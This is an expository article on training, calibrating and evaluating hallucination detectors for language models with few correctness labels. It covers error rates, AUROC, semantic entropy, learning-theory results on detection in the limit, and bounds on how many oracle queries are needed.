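# Training and Calibrating Hallucination Detectors with Few Correctness Labels

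## What a hallucination detector needs from a correctness oracle

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text whether or not it is true. Suppose a hospital library uses one to answer 10,000 questions about medicines, and a pharmacist has time to check 200 of the answers. The library has to accept or flag the other 9,800 without her, so it needs a hallucination detector. The detector gives each answer a score, higher for answers more likely to be correct, and the library flags answers that score below a threshold. The pharmacist is the correctness oracle, the source whose judgement counts as final. Each check is a query, which returns one label ("correct" or "incorrect"), and the 200 checks she has time for are the label budget. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement as a weak verifier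 backed by a strong one.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines a hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence. These are two separate tests. One of the paper's examples is a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. The answer "Charles Dickens" fails both tests. An answer that names the right author and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797 may be true, but it fails the second test if the reference text contains only the author's name.

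*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two tests formally. Both split an answer into separate claims. Under the faithfulness test, the answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support at least one claim. Under the factual test, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference or is a specific factual claim that is false. The tests agree on a bare correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail added, but a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks is a hallucination only under the faithfulness test. Faithfulness is the sensible test for a summary of a patient's record, because the summary should contain only what is in the record. For the library's open questions about medicines, the factual test is presumably the right one. The pharmacist has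 to know which test applies before she starts labeling.

### Measuring a detector's errors

In an example with invented counts, she has checked 200 randomly chosen answers and found 140 correct and 60 incorrect. The detector sorts answers into three score bands.

| Detector's score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 98 | 6 |
| Middle | 28 | 12 |
| Low | 14 | 42 |
| Total | 140 | 60 |

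If the library accepts only the high band, it accepts 6 of the 60 incorrect answers, a false acceptance rate of 10%, and flags 42 of the 140 correct answers, a false rejection rate of 30%. If it also accepts the middle band, the false acceptance rate rises to 30% and the false rejection rate falls to 10%. False acceptance is a share of the incorrect answers and false rejection a share of the correct ones, which is also how Kiyani and colleagues define them.

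The share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model errs, so neither rate gives it. Under the strict threshold, that share is 6 in 104, or about 6%. On harder questions, where the model gets half of 10,000 answers wrong, a detector with the same two rates would accept 4,000 answers, of which 500, or 12.5%, would be wrong.

To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The table yields 140 × 60 = 8,400 such pairs. The correct answer is in the higher band in 6,468 of them and the two tie in 1,512, so the AUROC is (6,468 + 756) / 8,400 = 0.86, compared with 0.5 for chance. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving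 every score leaves it unchanged, and a library cannot choose a threshold from the AUROC alone.

A calibrated score is more informative because it equals the share of answers with that score that are correct. In the table, the three bands are 94%, 70% and 25% correct, so a detector that scored them 0.94, 0.70 and 0.25 would be calibrated on these answers. Calibration is not enough either. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a verifier that always returns the overall share of correct outputs, here 0.70, is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no information about any particular output.

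### Three uses of a label

The pharmacist's labels can train the detector, set its threshold, or measure how often the finished detector errs. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of detection methods and benchmarks, notes that methods based on prompting or repeated sampling may need no training, while uncertainty scores typically need a calibrated threshold. It also notes that detectors made by fine-tuning a whole text model need far more labels than probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. Even so, two kinds of probe in *PARALLAX* (2026) came close to their best performance at about 250 labelled answers, which is more than the pharmacist's whole budget.

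Using the same labels for several purposes can give misleading results, most clearly when one of those purposes is training. A probe typically takes in thousands of activation values per answer. With more inputs than training examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. A perfect AUROC on the training answers is therefore no evidence that the probe has found anything related to correctness. The scores on those answers also lie further apart than scores on new answers will, so a threshold that looks right on the training set may be badly placed for the other 9,800 answers.

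Measuring error on the same labels used to set the threshold is a milder fault, because a single number has little room to overfit. Results from Valjakka and colleagues give a rough idea of the resulting bias. They flagged answers using BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, and compared the flags with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When they tuned and evaluated the threshold on the same 300 answers, kappa was 0.387 for one model's answers. When they chose the threshold on two thirds of the answers and applied it to the remaining third, in rotation, kappa was 0.318. For a second model's answers, both procedures gave 0.486. The bias can be small, but measuring it requires labels that weren't used to choose the threshold. Conformal methods, which set a threshold from ranked scores with an error guarantee, likewise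 need a calibration set that wasn't used in training.

The usual solution is to divide the labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, splits each dataset 60/20/20 into training, validation and test parts. The same split would leave 40 of the pharmacist's 200 labels for the final measurement, and about 12 of those would be for incorrect answers. If the detector accepted one more or one fewer of those 12 answers, the measured false acceptance rate would change by about eight percentage points.

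### Where labels come from

Human experts are the usual standard, but they are the slowest source of labels and do not always agree. Two annotators who independently labelled 300 answers for Valjakka and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.808, which is strong but imperfect agreement. Retrieval means searching for documents that support or contradict a claim. Another model usually has to read the results, and the method fails where the documents are missing or wrong. A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Its labels for formal statements are about as reliable as any, but somebody must first write the proof and translate the ordinary mathematics into the checker's language, and the translation can be wrong. The cheapest source is a stronger language model acting as judge. Li and colleagues took all their labels from one such model, GPT-4o-mini, which received the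 reference answers along with each response. Such a judge can easily apply a different test from the one its user intended.

### Four limits on access to the oracle

The most obvious limit is the number of queries. Even when there are enough labels overall, there are often too few of the rarer kind. If the model errs on 2% of questions, 200 random checks will find about four incorrect answers, which is too few for a detector to learn much from or for anyone to estimate a false acceptance rate.

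In other settings, labels are plentiful but mark only correct statements. An encyclopaedia, for example, supplies many true statements but hardly any false ones marked as false. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model this case by treating the facts as an unknown set of true statements, one of a list of candidate sets, and any output outside it as a hallucination. They prove that for most such lists, a detector trained only on true statements cannot reliably determine whether a language model hallucinates, however long it runs, because true statements can never rule out a candidate set that contains all the facts and some false statements. If the training data also include false statements labelled as false, detection is possible for every countable list, but the theorem guarantees only eventual success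 and does not specify how many labels are needed.

A correctness oracle can also return wrong labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) uses the learning-theory notation EX(c, D) for an oracle that draws examples from a distribution D and labels each according to the ground truth c. It contrasts this with a faulty oracle, which may corrupt examples, even in ways that depend on what it returned earlier. Errors that affect correct and incorrect answers equally add noise, while errors that favor one label introduce a bias that further queries will not remove.

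Valjakka and colleagues found leanings of that kind in an audit of 900 answers, 499 of which their human annotator had judged correct and 401 hallucinated. When the prompt asked whether the reference supported the answer, the judge GPT-5.4 labelled 381 of the correct answers as hallucinations and missed only 4 of the real hallucinations. When the prompt asked about factual correctness instead, it mislabelled 76 correct answers and missed 47 hallucinations. Capability alone does not explain the result, since Claude Opus 4.7, another frontier model, mislabelled only 84 correct answers under the first prompt. The judges probably rejected correct answers because they contained true details that the short references lacked. When the researchers removed these details, the share of correct answers wrongly labelled fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. They advise first checking any automatic labeller against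 a small human-labelled set, so an automatic oracle still requires some human labels.

Finally, the operator may learn whether an output is correct only if somebody sends it for checking. Suppose the library accepts the high and middle bands and the pharmacist checks only the flagged answers. She finds 14 correct and 42 incorrect ones, but never sees the 18 incorrect answers that the library accepted. The only errors on her list are ones the detector caught, so she cannot estimate the false acceptance rate from it, however long it grows. To address this gap, Kiyani and colleagues use an algorithm that always queries the oracle about outputs with middling scores and also sends it a small random share of the confidently accepted and rejected ones.

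### Scores that need no labels

Some detectors can score answers without an oracle's labels. The best-known method is semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) bases it on the idea that a model which does not know an answer will give different answers on different tries. The method samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning, putting two answers together if a language model judges that each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. In the simpler version, pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers fall in one group, H is 0. If seven fall in one group and three in another, H is 0.61, and if all ten fall in different groups, H is 2.30. Low entropy suggests a correct answer, so a detector uses −H as its score.

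Token probability takes less compute than semantic entropy because it needs only one answer. A language model writes in tokens, or word-pieces, and assigns each a probability given the text so far. The score is the average logarithm of these probabilities over the answer. It mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability even though they mean the same thing. Standard semantic entropy also uses token probabilities, but it first adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning.

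Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The ranking was different on the question-answering datasets of Li and colleagues, with answers from Llama-3.1-8B, where semantic entropy scored 0.625, compared with 0.760 for a token-probability score and 0.810 for the trained probe SAPLMA. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question instead of ten and used newer models, and either difference could have affected the results. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may vary their answers little even when uncertain, which pushes the entropy towards zero.

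*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes detection as estimating the entropy and then applying a threshold to it. Whatever the entropy's AUROC, that threshold has to come from elsewhere. Rescaling the entropy does not provide one. *HalluScan* (2026) divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The seven-to-three split then scores 0.27, but this does not mean a 27% chance of error. The real chance depends on the model and the questions, and finding it requires checking answers.

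This problem is worst at the low end of the scale. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that a model repeated, in meaning, in all of 15 further samples. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54 on these errors across four models and two datasets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. This follows almost by definition, since full agreement means zero entropy. But the AUROC of token probability also fell, to between 0.46 and 0.63. In the Llama and Qwen model families, repeated errors did not become rarer as models grew, while varying errors did. An operator therefore cannot tell from the samples alone whether many or few zero-entropy answers are wrong.

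Labels also help in choosing among the scores. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on labelled examples to estimate the best performance any detector could achieve using only agreement among samples. The best existing score came close to that ceiling in each setting, but the best score varied with the model and the dataset. To exceed the ceiling, they compare the model's answers with those of a second language model, but only when the first model's agreement with itself is intermediate. The procedure has three thresholds, and measuring the error rates for any choice of thresholds requires answers labelled for correctness.

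## Proofs about which kinds of label make detection possible

Karbasi and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealised game. The first covers a detector that sees only true statements, such as those in an encyclopaedia, and the second covers one that also sees labelled falsehoods. The theorems' relevance to a real detector depends on that game's rules.

### The game

The game starts with a countable domain of statements, meaning that one could number them all, and a countable list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, … Each language is a set of statements and represents a possible world in which those statements are true and all others are false. An adversary secretly picks one candidate as the true language K. It also picks a set G, which stands for everything the language model can output and need not be one of the candidates. The model hallucinates if G contains at least one statement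 outside K.

The adversary then lists the members of K one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every member eventually appears. After each item, the detector outputs "hallucination" or "no hallucination". It succeeds if every output is correct from some finite step on, and it does not have to identify that step. A collection allows detection in the limit if a single detector succeeds for every choice of K, G and list.

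At each step the detector may ask any finite number of questions about whether a statement belongs to a given candidate language or to G, but it may not ask whether a statement belongs to K. It learns about K only from the list, so labels are scarce here, as they are for the hospital library, although the pharmacist can choose which answers to check. Letting the detector query G directly is a generous assumption, because an operator can sample a real model's answers, but a statement missing from a thousand samples may still appear in the next one.

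### Why detection is as hard as identification

In 1967 E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit, a model of language learning with the same adversary and list but no G. After each item the learner names a candidate language, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on one that equals K. Karbasi and colleagues prove that, for any countable collection of languages, detection from true statements alone is possible if and only if identification from them is possible. They prove this by showing how to turn a detection algorithm into an identification algorithm and vice versa.

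Given an identifier, the detector runs it on the list and uses the identifier's current guess in place of K. The detector also numbers every statement in the domain, and at step t it searches the first t statements for one that is in G but not in the guess. If it finds one, it outputs "hallucination". From some step on, the guess equals K. If G lies inside K, no search after that step will find such a statement. If G contains a falsehood, that falsehood has some number in the domain, say 5,000, and every search will find it once the guess equals K and t has reached 5,000.

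The converse, that a learner given a detector can find K, takes more work to prove. The learner can start by removing every candidate that lacks a listed statement, which eventually eliminates any candidate that lacks a member of K. But this never removes a candidate that contains all of K plus some falsehoods. So the learner gives each remaining candidate to the detector as G, as though a language model had produced exactly those statements. A candidate that contains falsehoods then counts as a hallucinating model, and the detector eventually flags it.

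At step t, the learner looks at the first t candidates and guesses the lowest-numbered one that fits the list and that the detector currently passes. Only finitely many candidates come before the first copy of K. Any that lacks a member of K stops fitting the list once that member appears, and any that contains all of K and more is permanently rejected by the detector after finitely many steps. K itself always fits the list, and the detector passes it from some step on, so the learner's guess eventually settles on the first copy of K.

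In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections allow identification. Her condition also determines which collections allow detection, because the two problems are equivalent. It requires every candidate L to have a finite "tell-tale" set T of its members, such that no candidate containing T is a proper subset of L (a subset that lacks at least one member of L). Once all of T has appeared on the list, the learner can guess L knowing that the true candidate is not a proper subset of it.

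Any finite collection meets the condition, because T can include, for each smaller candidate, one member of L that the smaller candidate lacks. A collection in which no candidate contains another also meets it. For example, if the domain consists of question-and-answer pairs and each question has exactly one right answer, then knowing that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice* rules out every other author. Labelled falsehoods can be necessary only when one candidate contains another, so that everything true in one world is also true in another that has further truths. Open-ended questions about medicines seem closer to this case, because a list of a drug's known side effects doesn't show that the drug has no others.

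### A list that pauses and resumes

One collection that fails the condition consists of the set of all natural numbers and, for each n, the set of numbers from 1 to n. Each number stands for a statement, so either all statements are true or only the first n are, for some n. The set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale set, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside the set that runs from 1 to its largest member.

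Now let G be all the natural numbers. The right verdict is "no hallucination" if K is everything and "hallucination" if K stops at some n. The free questions are no help, since every number belongs to G and the detector knows the candidates already. The adversary counts upwards and watches the verdicts. Once the detector answers "no hallucination", the adversary pauses and repeats its last number until the verdict changes, then resumes counting. With invented stopping points, the list might begin like this:

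| What the adversary lists | K, if this went on for ever | Verdict the detector must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, … | all numbers | no hallucination |
| pauses at 7: 7, 7, 7, … | 1 to 7 | hallucination |
| resumes: 8, 9, 10, … | all numbers | no hallucination |
| pauses at 19: 19, 19, 19, … | 1 to 19 | hallucination |

If the detector fails to switch at some stage, the adversary continues with that row forever, and the detector is wrong about the resulting K. If the detector switches every time, the list eventually includes every natural number, so K is the set of all natural numbers. The correct verdict is then "no hallucination", but the detector has answered "hallucination" infinitely often. The detector fails in both cases, however much computing power it has.

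The same trick defeats detection for far more familiar collections. Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination*, note that identification is impossible even for the regular languages, which are those a machine with a fixed finite memory can recognise. This collection includes every finite set of strings as well as infinite ones, so an adversary can again pause and resume.

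Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly illustrate the impossibility with a different collection, in which the i-th language contains all multiples of i. The greatest common divisor of the numbers listed so far is always a multiple of i, and it equals i once i appears, so a learner that guesses the greatest common divisor identifies K. In Angluin's terms, i alone is a tell-tale set. The June 2025 version still contains this example, but the theorem does not depend on it.

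### What a negative label adds

In Karbasi and colleagues' second theorem, the adversary must instead list every statement in the domain, including false ones, and label each accurately. Detection is then possible for every countable collection. The proof uses a detector that answers "hallucination" if any statement labeled "incorrect" so far belongs to G, and "no hallucination" otherwise. If G lies inside K, it contains no false statements, so the detector is right from the first step. If G contains a false statement, the adversary must list it at some finite step, and the detector is right from then on.

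In the example with the natural numbers, the adversary can no longer pause at 7 for ever, because 8 has to appear with a label. If K is the segment from 1 to 7, the label on 8 is "incorrect", which proves that the model hallucinates because G contains 8. If K contains every natural number, no negative label ever arrives and "no hallucination" is right throughout. However, no finite number of positive labels can prove it, because K may still end somewhere beyond the largest number labelled.

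The detector in this proof only looks up known falsehoods and checks whether the model can output them. It doesn't use the positive labels or the candidates, and it learns nothing about truth in general. It judges the model as a whole, but the hospital library needs a judgment on each answer, which is harder to get. Suppose the labels mark 3 as correct and 5 as incorrect. They prove that the model hallucinates, but they don't settle whether 4 is true.

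A detector has to identify K to judge individual statements, including ones the list has not reached. Gold also proved that labelled examples make this possible for every countable collection. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the argument. The learner always guesses the lowest-numbered candidate that agrees with every label so far. Each candidate numbered before K differs from K on some statement, and the label on that statement eliminates that candidate. False statements now carry labels too, which rules out candidates that are too large. In the example, the labels "correct" on n and "incorrect" on n + 1 together identify K.

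### How far the two theorems reach

Both theorems only describe behavior in the limit, so the adversary may withhold the label on 8 for a billion steps. Until then, the detector in the second theorem gives the wrong verdict, with no sign of the error. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples reliable detection needs.

The impossibility result also depends on G being infinite. If a language model's answers have a maximum length, it can produce only finitely many of them, and true statements alone are then enough for any collection. The detector answers "hallucination" until every member of G has appeared on the list, which eventually happens if and only if they are all true. In effect, it treats each answer as false until the answer is listed. This detector meets the formal definition but would be useless to the library, which would have to wait until the encyclopaedia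 had printed every true answer the model could give. Success in the limit therefore seems to be a very weak guarantee, and a proof of impossibility in the limit may not hold once answer length is bounded, even if the bound is far too large to matter in practice.

Other simplifications affect the two theorems differently. The game has no prompts, so a statement is true or false by itself, whereas a real answer is right or wrong only as a reply to some question. Karbasi and colleagues believe that their results extend to prompts, and treating each question and its answer as one statement would probably cover many cases. They also assume that the data contain no errors. They defend such simplifications by arguing that an impossibility that holds under ideal conditions should also hold under worse ones. This is a good defence of the first theorem but not of the second, which is a possibility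 result, because a detector that works when every statement eventually receives a perfect label may well fail when most statements never receive one.

In some domains no automatic source could supply all the labels. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) restates the classical result that no computable system can correctly answer every yes-or-no question in a sufficiently expressive domain, with the halting problem as the standard example. The game requires slightly less, only that each label arrive eventually. A program that searches all the proofs of a formal theory will eventually label every statement the theory proves or refutes. But it will never label the statements the theory leaves open, and if all of a model's falsehoods are among these, the detector will pass the model forever. In medicine the obstacle is practical, since nobody has time to check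 most of what a model could write.

### Wrong labels and partial labels

Karbasi and colleagues also leave open whether detection is possible with noisy negative examples. In the worst case, a single wrong label makes it impossible. Take two candidates, one in which every statement is true and one in which every statement except s is true, and let G contain every statement. The adversary labels all the other statements "correct" and lists s twice, once as "correct" and once as "incorrect". If one label may be wrong, it could be either label for s, so no detector can determine whether the model hallucinates. This example depends on an adversary choosing the error. If labelling errors were independent and rarer than correct labels, further checks of s would establish whether it is true.

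An algorithm can learn to produce true statements from much worse data than it needs to learn to detect false ones. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that for every countable collection of infinite languages, an algorithm can learn from true statements alone to output only new true statements from some step on. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that generation remains possible for all countable collections even when the list of examples includes infinitely many false statements, provided that their share of the list tends to zero. They also show that this condition is necessary.

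*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a label that carries less information than "correct" or "incorrect". The learner sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one statement in each pair is true, but is never told which. Every true statement must appear in some pair. An identifier that works from such pairs can also be turned into a detector, because the conversion described above uses only the identifier's guesses.

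Pairs that hide which statement is true can make it impossible to identify K. Suppose one candidate contains a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and the other contains b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, with no statement in common. A single true statement would settle which is K, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂} and so on fit both candidates equally well. Li and colleagues prove that error-free pairs suffice exactly when two conditions hold. The collection must satisfy Angluin's condition, and any two candidates that each contain a statement the other lacks must share at least one statement and together cover the whole domain. Error-free pairs therefore suffice for strictly fewer collections than error-free true statements do, so they cannot replace explicit negative labels.

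Pairs can be better evidence than a list of true statements when the data contain errors. Suppose each candidate omits exactly one statement. If the list may contain one mistake, a list of the entire domain fits every candidate, so identification is impossible. Every uncorrupted pair contains the one false statement, so a learner can identify the candidate by counting, for each statement, the pairs that do not contain it. This works for any finite number of corrupted pairs, even if the learner does not know the number. If the number of corrupted pairs may grow without limit, however slowly, then for any two candidates some stream of pairs fits both.

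### The claim about human feedback

Karbasi and colleagues present their second theorem as support for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training steers the model towards the outputs they prefer. They write that the theorem helps to explain why such methods "have proven indispensable" for reliable language models, but it supports that conclusion only weakly.

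RLHF changes the generator, while the theorem concerns a detector that judges a fixed set G. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a generator, by contrast, can eventually avoid falsehoods by learning from true statements alone. Negative feedback may still help, because their generator may produce an ever smaller part of the truth, and Karbasi and colleagues cite work in which negative examples help a generator cover more of the truth without hallucinating.

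Preference labels also differ from truth labels, because a rater can prefer one answer to another when both are false. Li, Jiang and colleagues treat a comparison of the form "x is better than y" as a separate kind of data from their pairs because it has a direction, but that direction is still not a truth label. Imamura cites research on sycophancy suggesting that human raters can prefer agreeable or convincingly written answers to truthful ones.

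Karbasi and colleagues call explicit negative examples "fundamentally necessary" for automated detection, but their theorem shows this only for collections that violate Angluin's condition, and only for a detector whose other information comes from true statements and the free questions. They list other forms of feedback as an open problem. The theorems support the narrower claim that labelled falsehoods can expose a detector that accepts too much, which a set of true statements may be unable to do. That is a reason to use part of a label budget to find incorrect outputs, whether or not anyone uses the labels for RLHF.

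### From any error to the share of errors

Operators already know that today's language models sometimes produce falsehoods, and they want to know how many. Karbasi and colleagues suggest a relaxed version of the game in which the detector decides only whether the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold c.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) defines a related quantity for generators. If Wₜ is the set of steps up to t at which the generator's output is wrong, its hallucination rate is the limit superior of |Wₜ|/t, roughly the highest share of errors it keeps returning to in the long run. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, the paper constructs a collection that allows generation at rate β but no lower. These collections are all uncountable, and the theorems do not provide a detector. The word "density" is ambiguous here, because it can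 refer to the share of steps that are wrong or the share of distinct statements that are false. A generator that repeats a few true statements very often can have a low rate even if most of the different statements it produces are false.

With perfect labels on the whole domain, the relaxed game is easy when the share of false statements among G's members, counted in a fixed order, converges to a value other than c. The detector fixes an order for the domain, waits until the first m statements all have labels, and calculates the share of G's members among them that are false. As m grows, its verdict on whether the share is above or below c eventually becomes correct and stays correct. If the share keeps crossing c, the verdict keeps changing. Because the order is arbitrary, the share may have little to do with how often a user of the library meets a false answer.

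That frequency is defined only relative to a probability distribution over outputs. *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* (Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju, 2026) replaces the adversary's list with n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The paper measures how much the expected error of the algorithm's chosen language exceeds the lowest error achievable within the collection. This measure is defined for finite n and does not assume that the true language is in the collection.

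## Proofs about how many oracle queries are needed

The theorems about detection in the limit do not establish how many labels a detector needs. A number can be derived if the outputs are random draws from one fixed distribution and the operator can tolerate a small share of mistakes.

The simplest bound is on the number of checks needed to find one false output. If a share ε of the outputs is false, n random checks all miss with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). To bring this down to δ, an operator needs about ln(1/δ)/ε checks, or about 300 when ε is 1% and δ is 5%. The pharmacist's 200 checks would miss every error 13% of the time. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises the count only to about 690, while lowering ε from 1% to 0.1% instead raises it to about 3,000.

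*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses a count of the same form for testing a finished generator on its own samples. Using random labels cannot make this count much smaller. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers a verifier who must choose between two rules, each defended by a different prover, when one prover falsely claims that its rule makes no errors. With only random labels, the verifier cannot refute the claim until a label exposes an error, so for some classes of rules the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to 1/η, where η is the error the verifier will tolerate.

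### Learning a detector from random labels

Learning a detector means choosing one from a class H of candidates. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prove the standard bound for a finite class in which some candidate makes no errors. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with every label. A candidate with an error rate above ε agrees with n random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|e^(−εn). This falls to δ when

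n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose a detector has 20 on-off settings, which gives 2²⁰ candidates, or about a million. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is (13.9 + 3.0)/0.05, or about 340 labels. Doubling the number of candidates adds only 14 labels, but halving ε doubles the total.

A detector can meet the 5% target for overall error and still be useless. If the model errs on 2% of questions, a detector that accepts everything meets the target with an error of 2%. To guarantee a false acceptance rate of at most 10% in that case, the library would need an overall error of at most 0.2%, which raises the bound to about 8,400 labels.

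For infinite classes, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of outputs that the candidates can label in every possible way, replaces ln|H| up to logarithmic factors. A threshold on one score has VC dimension 1, and a linear probe with 4,096 inputs has VC dimension 4,097. At ε = 5%, dividing the probe's dimension by ε gives about 80,000 labels before constants and logarithms. Probes trained on a few hundred labels still often work, presumably because real activations are much easier to separate than the worst case.

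### When the learner chooses the queries

Choosing which outputs to check can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose the library ranks 10,000 answers by score, and there is an unknown boundary above which every answer is correct and below which every answer is wrong. The pharmacist checks the middle answer. If it is wrong, so is everything below it, and she next checks the middle of the upper half. If it is correct, she next checks the middle of the lower half. The boundary can fall in 10,001 places and each check halves the possibilities, so 14 checks locate it exactly. If she checked answers at random, she would need about 60 checks to be 95% sure of finding a threshold that misjudges at most 5% of the answers.

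Noise removes much of this saving. One wrong label at the first step sends the search into the wrong half, and later steps can't correct it. If the pharmacist makes occasional independent mistakes, she can repeat each check a few times. But if correct and incorrect answers overlap in score, as they did in the three-band example, repeating a check returns the same label and no perfect cut exists. She then has to estimate the share of correct answers around each possible cut. Telling a region that is 45% correct from one that is 55% correct takes about 270 labels, with a 5% chance of error either way. Choosing carefully which answers to label within the region doesn't help, because each is almost as likely to be correct as incorrect.

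Random sampling also needs more labels when no candidate is perfect. By a standard argument using Hoeffding's inequality, about 14,000 labels are enough to choose, from the million candidates above, one whose error is within five percentage points of the best. The bound was 340 when one candidate was perfect. A single disagreement no longer eliminates a candidate, so the learner has to compare error rates. This takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

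In theory, a learner could use membership queries, which ask about any output, including ones the model never wrote. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, restate a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman. It shows that when the learner knows nothing about the distribution and there may be no perfect candidate, every class it can learn with membership queries can also be learned from random examples. Queries could still bring smaller savings, because the theorem only concerns whether a class is learnable. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they do speed up learning for some classes when the distribution is known. Lange and Qiao's own results concern computing time, not the number of labels.

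A richer class of detectors can remove the saving even without noise. Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 answers is wrong and the score doesn't help identify it. Each candidate detector rejects a different single answer, so finding that an answer is correct eliminates only one candidate. Finding the right detector can take 9,999 checks, regardless of the order in which answers are checked.

The disagreement coefficient θ measures where a problem falls between these two cases. For a given r, it considers the share of outputs on which at least one candidate within error r of the true detector disagrees with it. θ is the largest value of that share divided by r, over all r of at least ε. For thresholds, θ is at most 2, because nearly correct thresholds disagree with the true one only near its cut. When the candidates are detectors that each reject a different single answer, all of them are nearly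 correct but together they disagree about every answer, so θ can reach its maximum of 1/ε. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives the usual rate for chosen queries without noise as about Dθ ln(1/ε), where D is the VC dimension. This rate grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε when θ is a small constant, but it is no better than the rate for random labels when θ is 1/ε.

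### Learning a generator with an invalidity oracle

Hanneke and colleagues use the oracle to improve the generator itself. Their learner has a family Q of candidate generators, random examples of real data, and an oracle that identifies whether any given output is invalid. For formulas in the typesetting language LaTeX, the compiler could serve as the oracle. The learner must find a generator for which at most a fraction ε₂ of outputs are invalid. The generator's loss, a bounded measure of how poorly it covers the real data, must also be within ε₁ of the lowest loss among the fully valid generators in Q.

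If the result has to be a member of Q, the number of queries needed can be exponential. Hanneke and colleagues illustrate this with a family in which generator i outputs 0 half the time and the number i the other half. The real data are all zeros, and the only valid outputs are 0 and one hidden number. Every generator fits the data equally well, but only the one that outputs the hidden number is valid. Each query about a number rules out at most one generator, so finding the valid one among a million takes about 500,000 queries on average. Their formal proof uses uniform distributions over boxes in d dimensions, for which the number of queries grows exponentially with d.

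If the result need not belong to Q, the learner in this example can output 0 every time, which is always valid and covers the data perfectly. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of queries is always enough when the result can lie outside Q.

Their algorithm first rules out every generator in Q that could produce an output already known to be invalid, then picks the remaining one that best fits the data. It draws samples from this generator and sends them to the oracle. If all are valid, it stops. Otherwise, it adds the invalid ones to its list and picks again, for at most R rounds, with R proportional to 1/ε₁. If no generator passes, it chooses one of the R rounds at random and samples from that round's generator. It releases a sample if the generator from some later round could also have produced it, and otherwise releases an output it knows to be valid.

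The filter works because every later generator excludes the invalid examples found earlier. With enough samples per round, the invalid outputs that the source shares with any one later generator make up less than ε₂/R of the source's output, so those it shares with at least one later generator make up less than ε₂. The filter also reduces coverage only slightly, because for any real example, at most one round's generator can produce it while no later one can. A randomly chosen round therefore loses on average at most 1/R of the real data.

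A polynomial number of queries can still be large. The number is proportional to ln|Q|/(ε₁²ε₂). With |Q| = 2²⁰ generators, a loss between 0 and 1, and both tolerances (ε₁ and ε₂) at 5%, that expression is about 110,000 before constant factors.

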